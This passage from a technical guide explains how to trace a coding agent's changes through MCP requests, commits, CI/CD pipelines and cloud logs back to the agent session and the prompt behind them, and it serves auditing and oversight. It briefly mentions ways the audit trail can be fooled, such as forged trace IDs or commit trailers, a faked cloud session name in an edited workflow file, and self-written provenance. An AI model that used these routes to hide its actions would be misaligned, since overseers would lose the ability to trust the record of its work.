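A real request also has to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Most reserved names in `_meta` need a prefix, but these three don't, because some software already used the plain names. According to the Model Context Protocol, adding a prefix would break the matching of traces and logs.

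A client may omit the reserved field `traceparent`, but if it includes the field, the value must follow the W3C format. The MCP software kit for Ruby guarantees that it will pass the three values through unchanged, as Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains. The server's developer still has to log them. A server that accepts HTTP requests should check both the header described in Claude Code's documentation and `_meta`, which the specification describes.

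A proxy can help when a server logs too little. MCP now copies some message fields into HTTP headers so that proxies and monitoring tools can process traffic "without deep packet inspection" (Model Context Protocol). A proxy in front of the shop's server could log the tool's name beside the `traceparent` header, even if the server logged neither.

The server shouldn't fall back on the connection or the client's name. According to the Model Context Protocol, one connection can carry unrelated requests from several conversations, and the protocol doesn't verify the name and version that a client reports. Tracing may eventually start earlier, in the programmer's editor. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects editors to coding agents, would reserve the same three names in that protocol.

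### Choosing what carries the identifier

Not every system accepts a `traceparent`. The practical alternatives differ in who can change the value and in whether the receiver will log it.

| Carrier | Who can set or alter it | Does the receiver log it? |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP header | The caller and any proxy on the way | Only if its operator sets this up |
| MCP `_meta` | The client and any proxy on the way | Only if the server's code does so |
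| Environment variable | The harness, and any command the agent runs | Only if the program reads it and logs it |
| Claim in a signed token | Only the authorization server; a later change breaks the signature | Only if the service saves the claim |
| Session name on temporary cloud credentials | Whoever requests the credentials; fixed until they expire | Yes, in CloudTrail |
| Query tag, a label attached to a database query | Whoever writes or forwards the query | Usually, where the database logs query text |

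A plain trace ID is easy to fake. An agent with a shell can send a web request with any header it likes, including a trace ID copied from a colleague's session, and the receiving system's log will then link the request to the wrong prompt. A signed claim in the token prevents this, but the authorization server sets the claim when it issues the token. One token may cover an hour of work and several prompts, so the claim is too coarse to identify each step.

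The shop should use both the token and the header. The token identifies the agent session and whom it is acting for, the header identifies the step that sent the request, and the receiving service logs the two together. If they disagree, the investigator should trust the token and treat the disagreement as a finding. Session names and query tags are for systems that accept neither. The harness or the MCP server should write these values, never the model.

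### The IETF draft on auditing agents

Trace Context was designed for finding faults in software. It has no fields for who acted, on whose behalf, or with what permission. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose to add these, and the second version of their draft, dated 7 September 2026, sorts the evidence into four types of record:

| Record type | What it captures | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, approvals, refusals | Ines's request at 09:12 |
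| Action | An operation, at the boundary where it took effect | The customer query at 11:52 |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, how much, and until when | `coding-agent` lets `report-checker` read customer records for half an hour |
| Authorization transition | A change in what someone may do, and what triggered it | Ines approves an export, which adds a permission |

The last type is the least familiar. It records changes to an agent's permissions during a task, which can happen when a person approves something or a token expires. With these changes in order, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at 11:52, even if its permissions have changed since.

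All four types share what the draft calls an audit context, which consists of the linking and identity fields from the sample record in the first section. Every participant writes its own records and passes the context on, so no central system has to match the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest passing the context in either new HTTP headers, such as `Audit-Trace-ID` and `Audit-On-Behalf-Of`, or a claim in the access token. They haven't settled how the headers would relate to `traceparent`, and two competing trace identifiers in one request would make tracing harder.

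Their example token, without its expiry times and permissions, reads:

```json
{
  "iss": "authz.example",
  "sub": "agent-42",
  "aud": "calendar.service",
  "audit": {
    "trace_id": "trace-abc",
    "parent_id": "int-001",
    "delegation_chain": ["user-123", "agent-42"]
  }
}
```

The draft's example conflicts with its text. The text makes a human user the `sub` of any token issued for the run, but the example has the agent in `sub` and the user only in the delegation chain. The text also leaves the cryptographic chain of actors in the `act` claim from RFC 8693, which the example omits. Given the example, software that expects a person in `sub` would report that `agent-42` authorised its own work. If the shop's token followed the text, it would have `ines@shop.example` in `sub`, `coding-agent` in `act`, and the `audit` claim beside them.

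The draft is also unclear about who writes the action records. In its overview, the agent writes them and outside services write a separate "service record", which isn't among the four types. Later it places action records at the boundary where the action took effect, which would normally mean that the service writes them. The difference matters because the design depends on not having to trust the agent's account of itself, and having the service write the records fits that aim better.

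Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that a shared identifier also reduces privacy, because it lets outsiders learn that a larger piece of work exists, roughly how big it is, and who took part. They suggest replacing the chain of participants with a meaningless identifier at the edge of an organisation, which has the same benefit and drawback as giving outside services a pseudonym for Ines.

In May, Kühlewind requested a "birds of a feather" session from the IETF in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). Engineers use these sessions to decide whether a topic deserves a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and its public history doesn't include a reason. According to Flanagan, a session under the same name nevertheless took place at the November meeting in San Francisco, but it isn't clear whether it led to a working group. Compliance with this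 draft isn't a sufficient reason to buy a product, but the four record types are already a useful checklist.

### Where identifiers get lost

In an early reply to the proposal, Sweeney, an engineer writing on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which some steps use cookies or API keys instead of OAuth tokens. Such steps are a practical weakness because a fixed API key can't carry a claim, so the next system receives the key but none of the information in the agent's token.

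Identifiers can also be lost when a job goes through a queue. For example, an agent asks for a customer export, and the service queues the job for another program to pick up ten minutes later. By then, the original request that carried the `traceparent` header has ended. Unless the service copied the header's value into the queued message, the second program starts a new trace with no connection to the first. If that program handles fifty messages in one batch, it can't use all fifty trace IDs as its own, so it has to record a link to each trace.

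A timer starts a scheduled job, so there is no incoming request. The shop's returns report runs at 02:00 under `report-runner`, which now has access to every bucket. The agent didn't read those buckets, but its change allowed the job to read them. Reusing the agent's trace ID for every nightly run would make it harder to tell the job's reads from the agent's own actions. It's better to give each run its own trace and store the job's definition with the ID of the session that last changed it.

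Services that act under their own role cause the two breaks from the first section. The trace ID stops at the MCP server unless the server adds a tag to its query. The pipeline starts when Tomas merges a pull request, and his click in a web browser isn't connected to the agent's trace. The identifier must therefore be stored in something durable, such as the commit, until the pipeline runs.

If a company's own check postpones a tool call, Claude Code saves the trace context so that, when the session resumes, the call joins the trace of the prompt that led to it. The same method works for queues and approvals if the system that stores the unfinished work also stores its identifier.

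### How small losses add up

The cloud change at 11:46 depends on five handoffs: from the session to the commit, from the commit to the pull request, from there to the pipeline run, from the run to its temporary cloud credentials, and from the credentials to the cloud's log entry. Suppose each one keeps the identifier 95% of the time, and that losses at one have nothing to do with losses at another. The share of chains that survive from end to end is

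0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

or about 77%. Nearly a quarter of the changes would be untraceable by identifier, although every team involved could truthfully report 95%. For 95% of whole chains to survive, each handoff would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

The 95% is assumed, not measured, and it is doubtful that the handoffs fail independently. Suppose each of five handoffs loses five of 100 chains. If every handoff loses the same five, perhaps because they come from one laptop with an old harness, 95 chains survive, but if no two handoffs lose the same chain, only 75 survive. Each handoff's average is 95% in both cases, so the shop has to follow individual chains from end to end to tell them apart.

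In practice, a given route also tends to lose the identifier either every time or never, because someone either configured each handoff to pass it or didn't. The shop's pipeline uses the same session name for every run, so the fourth handoff always fails, and the survival rate for cloud changes is zero however well the other four handoffs work.

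## Tracing a commit or pull request to the agent session

The first two of those five handoffs, from the session to the commit and from the commit to the pull request, are among the easiest to fix because a commit message can hold an identifier. GitHub now adds one automatically to its own agent's commit messages. Suppose the shop keeps its code on GitHub.

### From a suspect line to a session on GitHub

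GitHub's Copilot coding agent runs in the cloud and works in the background on tasks that people delegate to it. If Ines had given it her request, an investigator worried about the line that opens every bucket could proceed as follows:

1. Run `git blame` on the role's definition file. The command shows which commit last changed each line, in this case `c4e1`. If that commit only reformatted the file, repeat the command on the version before it.
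2. Open `c4e1` on GitHub and follow the link to pull request 482.
3. Read the commit's author and its trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of the message.
4. Open the address in the `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer to reach the session log.
5. Search the enterprise's audit log for `actor:Copilot` and find the entry for the opening of pull request 482.
6. Check that the session and user in that entry match the session log and the co-author.

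The commit and the audit log entry would look roughly like this:

```
commit c4e1
Author: Copilot

    Let report-runner read the returns data

    Co-authored-by: Ines <ines@shop.example>
    Agent-Logs-Url: (address of the log for sess-71)
```

```
action            pull_request.create
actor_is_agent    true
agent_session_id  sess-71
user              ines
```

According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, Copilot is the author of every commit the agent makes, and the person who gave it the task is the co-author. So Ines may be a co-author without having written a line. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* defines `user` as the person who initiated the event, and `agent_session_id` appears only if the event came from an agent session. Together these fields identify the agent, the session and the person, and the session log contains the instruction.

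Step 6 matters because the author and trailers are ordinary text. Anyone can configure Git to write "Copilot" as the author, or paste in a trailer from another commit. GitHub writes the audit log entry itself, so it is the better evidence of who opened the pull request.

Several sessions can contribute to one pull request, so a mismatch doesn't always mean forgery. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of activity on GitHub's cloud agent platform, contains 635,886 sessions for 363,624 tasks, or about 1.7 sessions per task. One session may have opened the pull request and a later one made `c4e1`. The investigator should start with the session linked from the commit that changed the line.

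The dataset also shows that these links work on a large scale, by connecting prompts and tool calls to pull requests, users and the pipeline's workflow runs. Its compilers collected the logs from public repositories without needing developers to opt in, so anyone who gives the agent a task in a public repository should assume that outsiders can read the prompt.

If the agent used a sub-agent, the investigator should expand that part of the log, which GitHub collapses by default. Copilot often uses a sub-agent to research the code before making changes, so the sub-agent may have read a misleading comment.

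### When the agent runs on a developer's machine

In the original example, the agent used Ines's own credential, so both records show only her name:

```
commit c4e1
Author: Ines <ines@shop.example>

    Let report-runner read the returns data
```

```
action            pull_request.create
actor             ines
```

An enterprise can also stream a log of API requests, but GitHub's *Audit log streaming of API requests is generally available* (2025) says the log leaves out requests to public repositories. An API request at 09:20 would suggest that a program opened the pull request, but Ines could have made the request herself with a command-line tool.

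GitHub's audit log covers agent activity on the GitHub website but omits the prompts that users send to Copilot on their own machines. GitHub says that getting those prompts requires a custom solution. It says some companies send events from Copilot's command-line tool to their own logging service using hooks, which are small scripts that run at set points.

In July, GitHub opened a preview that closes part of the gap. It provides prompts, responses and tool calls from the cloud agent, the command-line tool and the supported code editors (GitHub, *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview*, 2026). GitHub lists it as available to enterprises with managed users, meaning accounts that the company controls, and to enterprises that use its data residency service. A small team with personal GitHub accounts can't use it.

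Eligible companies can stream the data to their own log system or request it through an API. The API returns only the last 48 hours of data, so a company can look further back only if it was already streaming.

Each streamed record contains one request or response, with the user's numeric ID, the time, a GitHub request ID and the body. GitHub trims the body if the record would exceed 1 MB, and marks it as `truncated`. The documented fields don't include an agent session ID, so unless the body contains one, the investigator has to match these records to a pull request by user and time, which is unreliable if Ines ran two sessions that morning. The preview covers only Copilot, so it wouldn't help if she used another company's agent with her GitHub token.

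The shop can create the missing link by having its harness install a Git hook that adds the trailer `Agent-Session: sess-71` to every commit made during the session, so that the value doesn't depend on the model. The investigator should still check that `sess-71` contains the tool call that created the commit, because a person or another agent could copy the trailer. For older commits without the trailer, the investigator can search the stored tool results for "pull request 482".

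### Squash merges, rebases and signatures

A commit can change before it reaches the main branch, and some changes remove the trailers:

| Operation | Commit hash | Trailers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merge | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Rebase (replaying commits on a newer version of the code) | New | Git copies them unless someone edits the message |
| Cherry-pick (copying a commit to another branch) | New | Git copies them; the `-x` option also records the old hash |
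| Squash merge (combining a pull request's commits into one) | New | Depends on the repository's settings and on what the person merging keeps |

If a session record contains only the hash `c4e1`, it will not match any commit on the main branch after a squash merge, rebase or cherry-pick. A trailer usually survives a rebase or cherry-pick. After a squash merge, the investigator should check the pull request page, which normally still lists the original commits and their messages.

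Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, attribute a large gap between two counts of Codex activity to squash merges. AIDev, an existing dataset of pull requests by agents, lists 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex, but their own search of more than 180 million repositories found only 843 commits with a Codex mark. The two counts cover different periods, and the search used a deliberately strict pattern, so squashing may not account for the whole gap.

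Co-author trailers often survive in Copilot commits. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 85% of the Copilot commit messages it sampled. But the study identified those commits by Copilot's author account, so it missed any that had lost their Copilot author during a merge.

Git can sign a commit with a private key, and the signature covers the changed files, the author name and the message, including its trailers. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key signed this content. It doesn't prove that the author name is accurate, that the trailers are true, or that the key's owner signed it personally. If the agent on Ines's laptop can use her signing key, its commits will have a valid signature from her key.

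A signature made with a key that only the agent platform holds would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the commit came through that platform. Horikawa and colleagues recommend signed commit metadata as a record that survives edits and squash merges. An ordinary commit signature doesn't survive them, because each creates a new commit that needs a new signature. The platform would have to store its signed statement somewhere else and link it to the final commit.

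### Recording which lines the agent wrote

One commit can mix the work of two sessions and a person, and a trailer can't show who wrote which line. Two open projects record this. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), published by the maker of a code editor with a built-in agent, is a proposed format for such records. The main part of a record for the shop might be:

```json
{
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "c4e1" },
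  "files": [{
    "path": "roles/report-runner.json",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "https://agents.shop.example/sess-71",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai" },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 14, "end_line": 14 }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The line numbers refer to the file as it stood at `c4e1`. To look up a line in today's file, the investigator runs `git blame` to find the commit, opens the record for that commit and file, and finds the range that includes the line. The contributor can be a person, an AI, a mixture of both, or unknown.

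A record can follow the format and still be useless for tracing, because both the commit and the conversation's address are optional. Cursor's shortest valid example records that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file but includes neither. The draft's schema also requires a two-part version number, such as "1.0", but its examples use "0.1.0", so a strict checker would reject them. *Agent Trace* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, rated the format "Assess" in April and reported early interest from teams.

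Git AI is a Git extension whose developers are now part of OpenAI. After each edit, file write or shell command by a supported agent, it compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. When someone commits, it stores these marks in a Git note, which is text attached to the commit outside its message.

| | Agent Trace | Git AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A data format | Software that records and stores attribution |
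| Link to the session | `url`, optional | `messages_url`, for each session |
| Storage | Left to each tool | Git notes or a hosted store |
| Rebases and squash merges | Left to each tool; an optional hash of the text helps to find moved lines | Rewrites the notes to match the new commits |
| Lines written by a script the agent ran | Should count as the agent's; the method is left to each tool | Marked after the shell command finishes |

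Git AI is the more useful of the two for a team that wants to trace lines now, but its documentation lists gaps, including `git mv`, which renames files. The documentation covers merges made on a website in a separate table. Tomas merges on GitHub's website, so the shop should test that case first.

Finding the session's address doesn't guarantee access to the session. Git AI's *Changelog* says that, on its hosted platform, only the person who created a session can read the raw transcript. That protects Ines's privacy, but an investigator who suspects her account would have to ask her for the transcript.

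A logging tool from Entire.io similarly links session transcripts to commits line by line. *SWE-chat* (2026) draws on this tool and contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. All the developers had opted in, so it shows that the method works for willing users. Birkholz and Heldt (2026), in *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, propose a single format for both the session record and the list of lines the session produced.

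### How many agent commits carry a mark

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents by mid-October 2025. Researchers can't calculate what share of all agent commits these traces represent, because they can't count the commits that left no trace. But they can measure how much a search for only one kind of trace misses.

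Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to late 2025. Searching for its bot account alone would have found 3.3% of them. Almost all the rest had a mark in the commit message. An investigator should therefore search the commit's author, its message and the pull request. The search should ignore capitalisation, because *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents write the co-author label in different ways.

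The marks can also be wrong. Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand and found that all the bot-account matches were correct, but only 75% of the message matches in their 2025 data and 90.5% in their 2026 data. An incomplete search pattern for one product caused some of the earlier errors. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) describes errors that occur when one agent quotes text containing another agent's mark.

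Some pull requests that researchers label as human disclose the use of an agent in their own text. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) puts the share at 5% or more of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human in AIDev. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) checked 200 and estimated 5.5%, with a range of 2.8 to 8.9%. A better search could fix these labelling errors. The figures don't measure how often developers use an agent without disclosing it.

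A missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote the code. Claude Code adds a co-author trailer by default, but users can replace it with any text, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026). Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off, and Microsoft changed the default for Copilot's trailer in three consecutive VS Code releases, according to Horikawa and colleagues.

Project rules also conflict. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 48.8% of the open-source AI policies it examined require disclosure. But `requests`, a Python project, tells contributors to remove any co-author tags for language models, so a contributor can follow the rules and leave no sign that a model was used.

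### Recognising agent commits without a mark

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five agents, and it identified the right agent with an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. This early result is promising for identifying agents without marks, but every pull request came from one of the five agents, so the test did not show whether the classifier can recognize pull requests from people or other agents.

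In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb added pull requests by people and removed text that identified the agent. The F1 score for telling agents from people was 0.89, on a sample with equal numbers of each.

Real repositories are not so evenly balanced. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, used visible marks to label the agents' commits, and then hid the marks from their detectors. In their main test, agents had made 5.9% of the commits. The best detector had a recall of 49.7% and a precision of 33.2%. For every 100,000 commits, that means:

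- Agents made 5,900, and the detector finds about 2,900 of them.
- It also flags about 5,900 commits labelled as human.

So two out of three flags are wrong. If agent and human commits were equally common, the same error rates would give a precision of about 89%, because there would be fewer human commits to flag by mistake.

The detectors rely mostly on how agents describe their work. The typical Claude Code commit message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for people in the same repositories. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits that were similar in both size and message length, their main detector did little better than chance on Claude Code. Ghaleb also found that the code added almost nothing to detection. A developer could probably defeat such a detector by asking the agent for short commit messages.

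Detectors also struggle with agents they haven't seen before. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, the main detector found 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at its chosen threshold. Even these tests may overstate how well the detectors work, because they use commits from people who left the marks on, and people who remove them may also edit the message or the code.

Horikawa and colleagues conclude that a detector can help decide which commits to review first but can't establish who wrote them. They advise maintainers who need to know who wrote a commit to require disclosure, for example with an automatic check for a trailer. Even a correct flag on `c4e1` would show only that some agent probably wrote it, and the shop's investigator would still have to search the session records to find `sess-71`.

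## Following a change through the CI/CD pipeline to the deployed system

A commit trailer can lead from `c4e1` to `sess-71`, but an investigator who starts from the cloud entry at 11:46 has to find the commit first. Tomas's merge and the shop's pipeline come between the commit and that entry. In this example, the pipeline runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service.

### The identifiers from merge to running system

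| Step | Record | Identifier at the shop | Link to an earlier step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Merge commit | Commit hash `b7d2` | Has `c4e1` as a parent |
| Pipeline run | Workflow run | Run 9034, attempt 1 | Lists `b7d2` |
| Build | Container image, if the run builds one | Digest `sha256:5e1b...` | A provenance attestation lists `b7d2` and run 9034 |
| Deployment | Deployment record | Deployment 311, environment `production` | Lists `b7d2` and links to the run |
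| Running system | Current state of the cloud | Image digest in use, or role name | The digest matches the image; for a role, only the cloud's log entry leads back |

An ordinary merge on GitHub creates a new commit, and run 9034 lists that commit, `b7d2`. The investigator therefore has to look for the agent's commit among the ancestors of `b7d2`. (For simplicity, the first section gave the run's hash as `c4e1`.) If someone reruns the workflow, the run ID stays the same and the attempt number goes up.

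A digest is a hash of an image's contents, so images with the same digest have the same contents. GitHub creates a deployment record when a job specifies a target environment. The record shows that the pipeline deployed `b7d2` at 11:46, but `b7d2` may no longer be running.

### The agent's run and the pipeline's runs

GitHub's hosted Copilot agent also works inside GitHub Actions. If Ines had used it, the shop would have at least three runs connected with pull request 482:

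| | Agent's run | Test run | Deployment run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts when | Ines assigns the task | The agent's commits reach the pull request | Tomas merges |
| Code it works on | The code before the agent's edit | A temporary merge of the pull request into the main branch | `b7d2` |
| What it leads to | The session log | Test results | The cloud change |

The temporary merge has its own hash, which never appears on the main branch. An investigator who finds an unknown hash in a test log should therefore search for the pull request number instead.

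Only the deployment run should be able to change the production cloud. If the agent's run appears in the cloud's log, the agent reached the cloud without going through Tomas's review, and the investigator should go straight to the session log. When the agent works on Ines's laptop, there is no agent run on GitHub.

### How the pipeline obtains cloud credentials

The pipeline could store a permanent cloud password, but many teams use OpenID Connect (OIDC) instead. OIDC is a standard, built on OAuth, that lets one service vouch for a user or program to another. At the shop it works as follows:

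1. The workflow file gives the job permission to request an identity token (`id-token: write`).
2. The job requests one, and GitHub issues a signed token that describes the run.
3. The job sends the token to AWS with the role it wants, `deploy`, and a session name.
4. AWS checks the signature and compares the token with the role's trust policy, the rules on who may take on the role.
5. AWS returns temporary credentials, and the job uses them to change `report-runner`.

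The token's main claims might be:

```json
{
  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "sub": "repo:shop/infra:environment:production",
  "repository": "shop/infra",
  "sha": "b7d2",
  "ref": "refs/heads/main",
  "workflow": "deploy",
  "event_name": "push",
  "actor": "tomas",
  "run_id": "9034",
  "run_attempt": "1",
  "check_run_id": "55120"
}
```

GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* defines `actor` as the account that initiated the run, which here is Tomas's because he merged the change. Nothing in the token refers to Ines or the agent. The newest claim is `check_run_id`, which GitHub (2025) added so that auditors could match a token to the exact job, since one run can contain several jobs.

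The `sha` claim, which identifies the commit, appears in GitHub's sample token but not in the reference's list of claims. The shop can check its own tokens with GitHub's debugging tool. Forgejo, a code host that organisations can run themselves, uses most of the same claim names, including `sha` and `run_id`.

Few of these claims reach the cloud's log:

| Claim | Can AWS check it before issuing credentials? | Does AWS log it? |
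|---|---|---|
| `sub`, `aud` | Yes | Yes, in the entry for the credential request |
| `repository`, `ref`, `workflow`, `actor` | Yes | Only if `sub` repeats it |
| `sha`, `run_id`, `run_attempt`, `check_run_id` | No | No |

The middle row became possible in February, when AWS (2026) announced that trust policies could check selected GitHub claims. GitHub's guide to using OIDC with AWS still says that AWS doesn't support custom claims. Checking the claims helps block the wrong workflow, but it doesn't add them to the log, and AWS marks them all as unavailable once the session has started. For logging, trackr.live's *GitHub OIDC to AWS* recommends using whatever information the subject claim contains.

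At the shop, the subject contains the repository and the environment. By default, it includes the branch only if the job has no environment and a pull request didn't trigger the run. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 have numeric IDs in the subject, as in `repo:shop@123456/infra@456789:...`, so a search for `repo:shop/infra` will miss them.

The entry for the permission change contains even less, because AWS logs only the role's identity after the credential request. In a sample entry from Gruntwork, which sells an infrastructure pipeline, the block for outside logins lists GitHub as the provider and has an empty set of attributes. So the 11:46 entry would show that some GitHub workflow used `deploy`, but not which repository the workflow came from.

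### Naming the cloud session after the run

The role's identity does include the session name, which the pipeline chooses. GitHub workflows usually log in through AWS's official action, a ready-made workflow step. The README reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Configure AWS Credentials* lists `GitHubActions` as the action's default session name and suggests using the run ID instead. GitHub's sample workflow uses the fixed name `samplerolesession`. Either fixed name makes every run look alike, which is the problem the shop has.

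One line in the workflow file fixes it:

```yaml
role-session-name: gha-${{ github.repository_id }}-${{ github.run_id }}-${{ github.run_attempt }}
```

The 11:46 entry would then contain `gha-456789-9034-1`, and the investigator could open attempt 1 of run 9034 directly. Gruntwork's pipeline puts the user and a request number in the session name but leaves out the repository, because AWS limits session names to 64 characters. To find the repository, Gruntwork suggests searching the repositories for a matching commit or asking the user. A numeric repository ID is short enough to fit in the session name, so the investigator wouldn't need to do either.

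The session name can be wrong because the workflow file sets it, and a coding agent may be able to edit that file. AWS can require the name to have a certain form, but it can't compare the name with `run_id`, so a workflow could use the number of someone else's run. The investigator should check that run 9034's log shows a login at the same time as the credential request.

A customised subject might be harder to fake. GitHub lets administrators choose which claims go into `sub`, which GitHub signs and AWS logs. GitHub's examples add claims such as the workflow's path but not `run_id`, so the shop would have to test whether GitHub accepts `run_id` there. The trust policy would also need a wildcard for the run ID, since it changes between runs. The shop should update the policy before customising the subject, because otherwise AWS may refuse the new tokens and deployments will fail.

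AWS also supports session tags, which are labels attached to temporary credentials. AWS's official GitHub action normally tags the session with the repository, workflow, actor, branch and commit, but not when the pipeline uses OIDC, the method the action's README recommends. GitHub doesn't support the tags natively. catnekaise describes a workaround that exchanges GitHub's token for one from Amazon Cognito, an identity service, with the chosen claims as tags. This works, but the shop would have to maintain another service that every deployment depends on. Most teams should fix the session name first.

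The investigator can also use the temporary access key ID to trace the permission change to the subject, because AWS includes the ID in the log entries for both the credential request and later calls. On GitHub, ianonavy (2022) proposed letting pipelines print this ID in their own logs, where the official action masked it. The ID doesn't give anyone access without the secret key.

### Provenance attestations, step by step

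The change to `report-runner` edits a setting and produces no file to deploy. Suppose instead that the agent had changed the report program, and the pipeline had built a container image from it. An investigator who finds the image running can trace it to its source using a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build process produced the image.

Three names come up here. in-toto is a framework that defines the general form of such statements. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a statement about a build should contain and how far to trust it. GitHub's artifact attestations are a service that creates, signs and stores them. The process is:

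1. The job builds the image from `b7d2` and calculates its digest.
2. GitHub's attestation action writes an in-toto statement. Its subject is the image's name and digest, and its predicate, the part that describes the subject, is in SLSA's provenance format.
3. The job uses its OIDC identity to obtain a short-lived signing certificate, which also includes the repository, commit and run.
4. The action signs the statement and stores it with GitHub.
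5. Later, someone runs `gh attestation verify` on the image. The command recalculates the digest, looks up the statement and checks the signature and the repository.

These are the fields that matter for tracing:

| Field | Value at the shop | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Report image, `sha256:5e1b...` | The running container |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Repository and commit `b7d2` | The merge, and so pull request 482 |
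| `externalParameters` | Path and branch of the workflow file | The build instructions |
| `invocationId` | Run 9034, attempt 1 | The build log |

A supplier's claim to provide "SLSA provenance" can refer to any of three levels in SLSA's Build track. At L1, the provenance exists but doesn't have to be signed, so it helps with mistakes but not forgery. At L2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance, which protects against tampering after the build. L3 also requires the platform to be hardened against tampering during the build. An investigation that may involve a compromised agent needs at least L2, because at L1 the agent could have written the provenance itself.

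Version 1.2 of SLSA also reintroduced a track for source code. Level 2 of that track covers history and provenance, and Level 3 covers the continuous enforcement of technical controls. Neither track requires a record of the prompt. Even a completely accurate attestation for the image can lead only to commit `b7d2`. To trace the change further, the investigator needs the agent's trailer or another statement about the commit.

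### Proposals for adding the agent to the attestation

An in-toto statement can describe anything with a hash, including a commit, and several projects have used these statements to record an agent's work. A draft dated 16 May, *Predicate Specification* (2026), defines a statement for every commit an agent makes. The statement links the commit's hash to the model, the agent's instructions and any human approval. It also classes authorship as human, AI-assisted or autonomous, and can include the fraction written by people.

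Patchwork, which runs after an agent's tool calls, comes closer to what the shop needs because its statement describes the agent session. Patchwork uses the commit hash as the statement's subject and stores the statement on the machine and in a Git note. The feature is off by default in version 0.6.9 while the format is still changing.

With such a statement, the chain for the report image would be:

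```
running image   sha256:5e1b...
  build attestation    sha256:5e1b... came from b7d2, run 9034
    Git history        b7d2 contains c4e1
      agent statement  c4e1 came from sess-71
```

The Git history step is easy to forget. A squash merge replaces `c4e1` with a new commit, so the agent's statement is still valid but describes a commit that nobody deployed. Someone has to record which commit replaced `c4e1`.

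As with signed commits, a statement signed on Ines's laptop is weaker evidence than one from a platform the agent doesn't control, such as GitHub's build attestation. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (2026), an Internet-Draft from April, addresses the similar problem that operators can alter their own audit logs. It calls for evidence that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation and that lets them detect omissions. Like the others, the draft is a proposal, and it is due to expire on 15 October. The shop can learn from it but can't yet expect its suppliers to support it.

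Evidence of what happened during the build can also be missing, which matters if an agent runs inside the pipeline. cicd-sensor's *Attestation predicate* defines a format for this runtime evidence, adapted from an early in-toto format. It warns that there is no settled industry standard and that the format will probably have breaking changes.

### Infrastructure code: plan and apply

The shop defines its cloud roles in files, and a tool such as Terraform changes the cloud to match them. The plan stage compares the files with the cloud and with the tool's record of it, called the state, and lists the changes it would make. The apply stage then makes those changes.

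Teams commonly run the plan when someone opens a pull request and the apply after the merge, so the two appear in separate runs:

| | Plan | Apply |
|---|---|---|
| Time and run | 09:21, run 9027 | 11:46, run 9034 |
| Code | Temporary merge of pull request 482 | `b7d2` |
| Content | "`report-runner`: read one bucket → read every bucket" | "1 changed" |
| Cloud log | Reads only | The permission change |
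| Evidence of | What Tomas could have seen before approving | What the pipeline did |

The investigator needs the apply log to explain the cloud entry and the plan to check whether the reviewer could see the wider access. If the plan listed forty changes and this one was near the end, his approval may deserve less weight.

The plan Tomas saw may not be the one the pipeline applied. If run 9034 applied the Terraform files directly, Terraform made a new plan at 11:46, which may include other people's changes since 09:21. If the pipeline instead applies a plan saved to a file, Terraform makes the changes in that plan, or stops with an error if the state has changed since the plan was made.

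A saved plan doesn't record the commit it came from. The shop should store the plan file's hash with the pull request number and the commit, and log the same hash during the apply run. It should also restrict access to the file, which can contain passwords.

An apply can also fail halfway. The cloud log then shows some of the planned changes under `gha-456789-9034-1`, and the rest may appear later under another attempt or run. An investigator who sees only the later entries could easily attribute the whole change to whoever fixed the failure.

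The plan stage also needs cloud credentials, and it runs on unapproved code. Terrateam, which makes a tool for running infrastructure code, warns that a malicious pull request could add or edit a workflow file, assume the same role and steal its credentials. It recommends a trust policy that accepts only the intended workflow file. The shop should also give the plan stage a separate read-only role. A credential request for `deploy` with a subject ending in `pull_request` would then be a clear sign that something is wrong.

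### Reruns

Suppose run 9034 fails at a later step, and Ines reruns it two days after the merge. The cloud log gets new entries under `gha-456789-9034-2`, although nothing new was merged. The run's `actor` is still Tomas, because GitHub records the person who asked for the rerun in a separate field, `triggering_actor`, which its reference doesn't list among the token claims. The investigator has to open attempt 2 on GitHub to see that Ines started it. Without the attempt number in the session name, her rerun would be hard to distinguish from the original deployment.

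Rerunning an old deployment deploys its original commit again, which can undo newer changes. In the deployment records, this looks like a recent deployment of an older commit.

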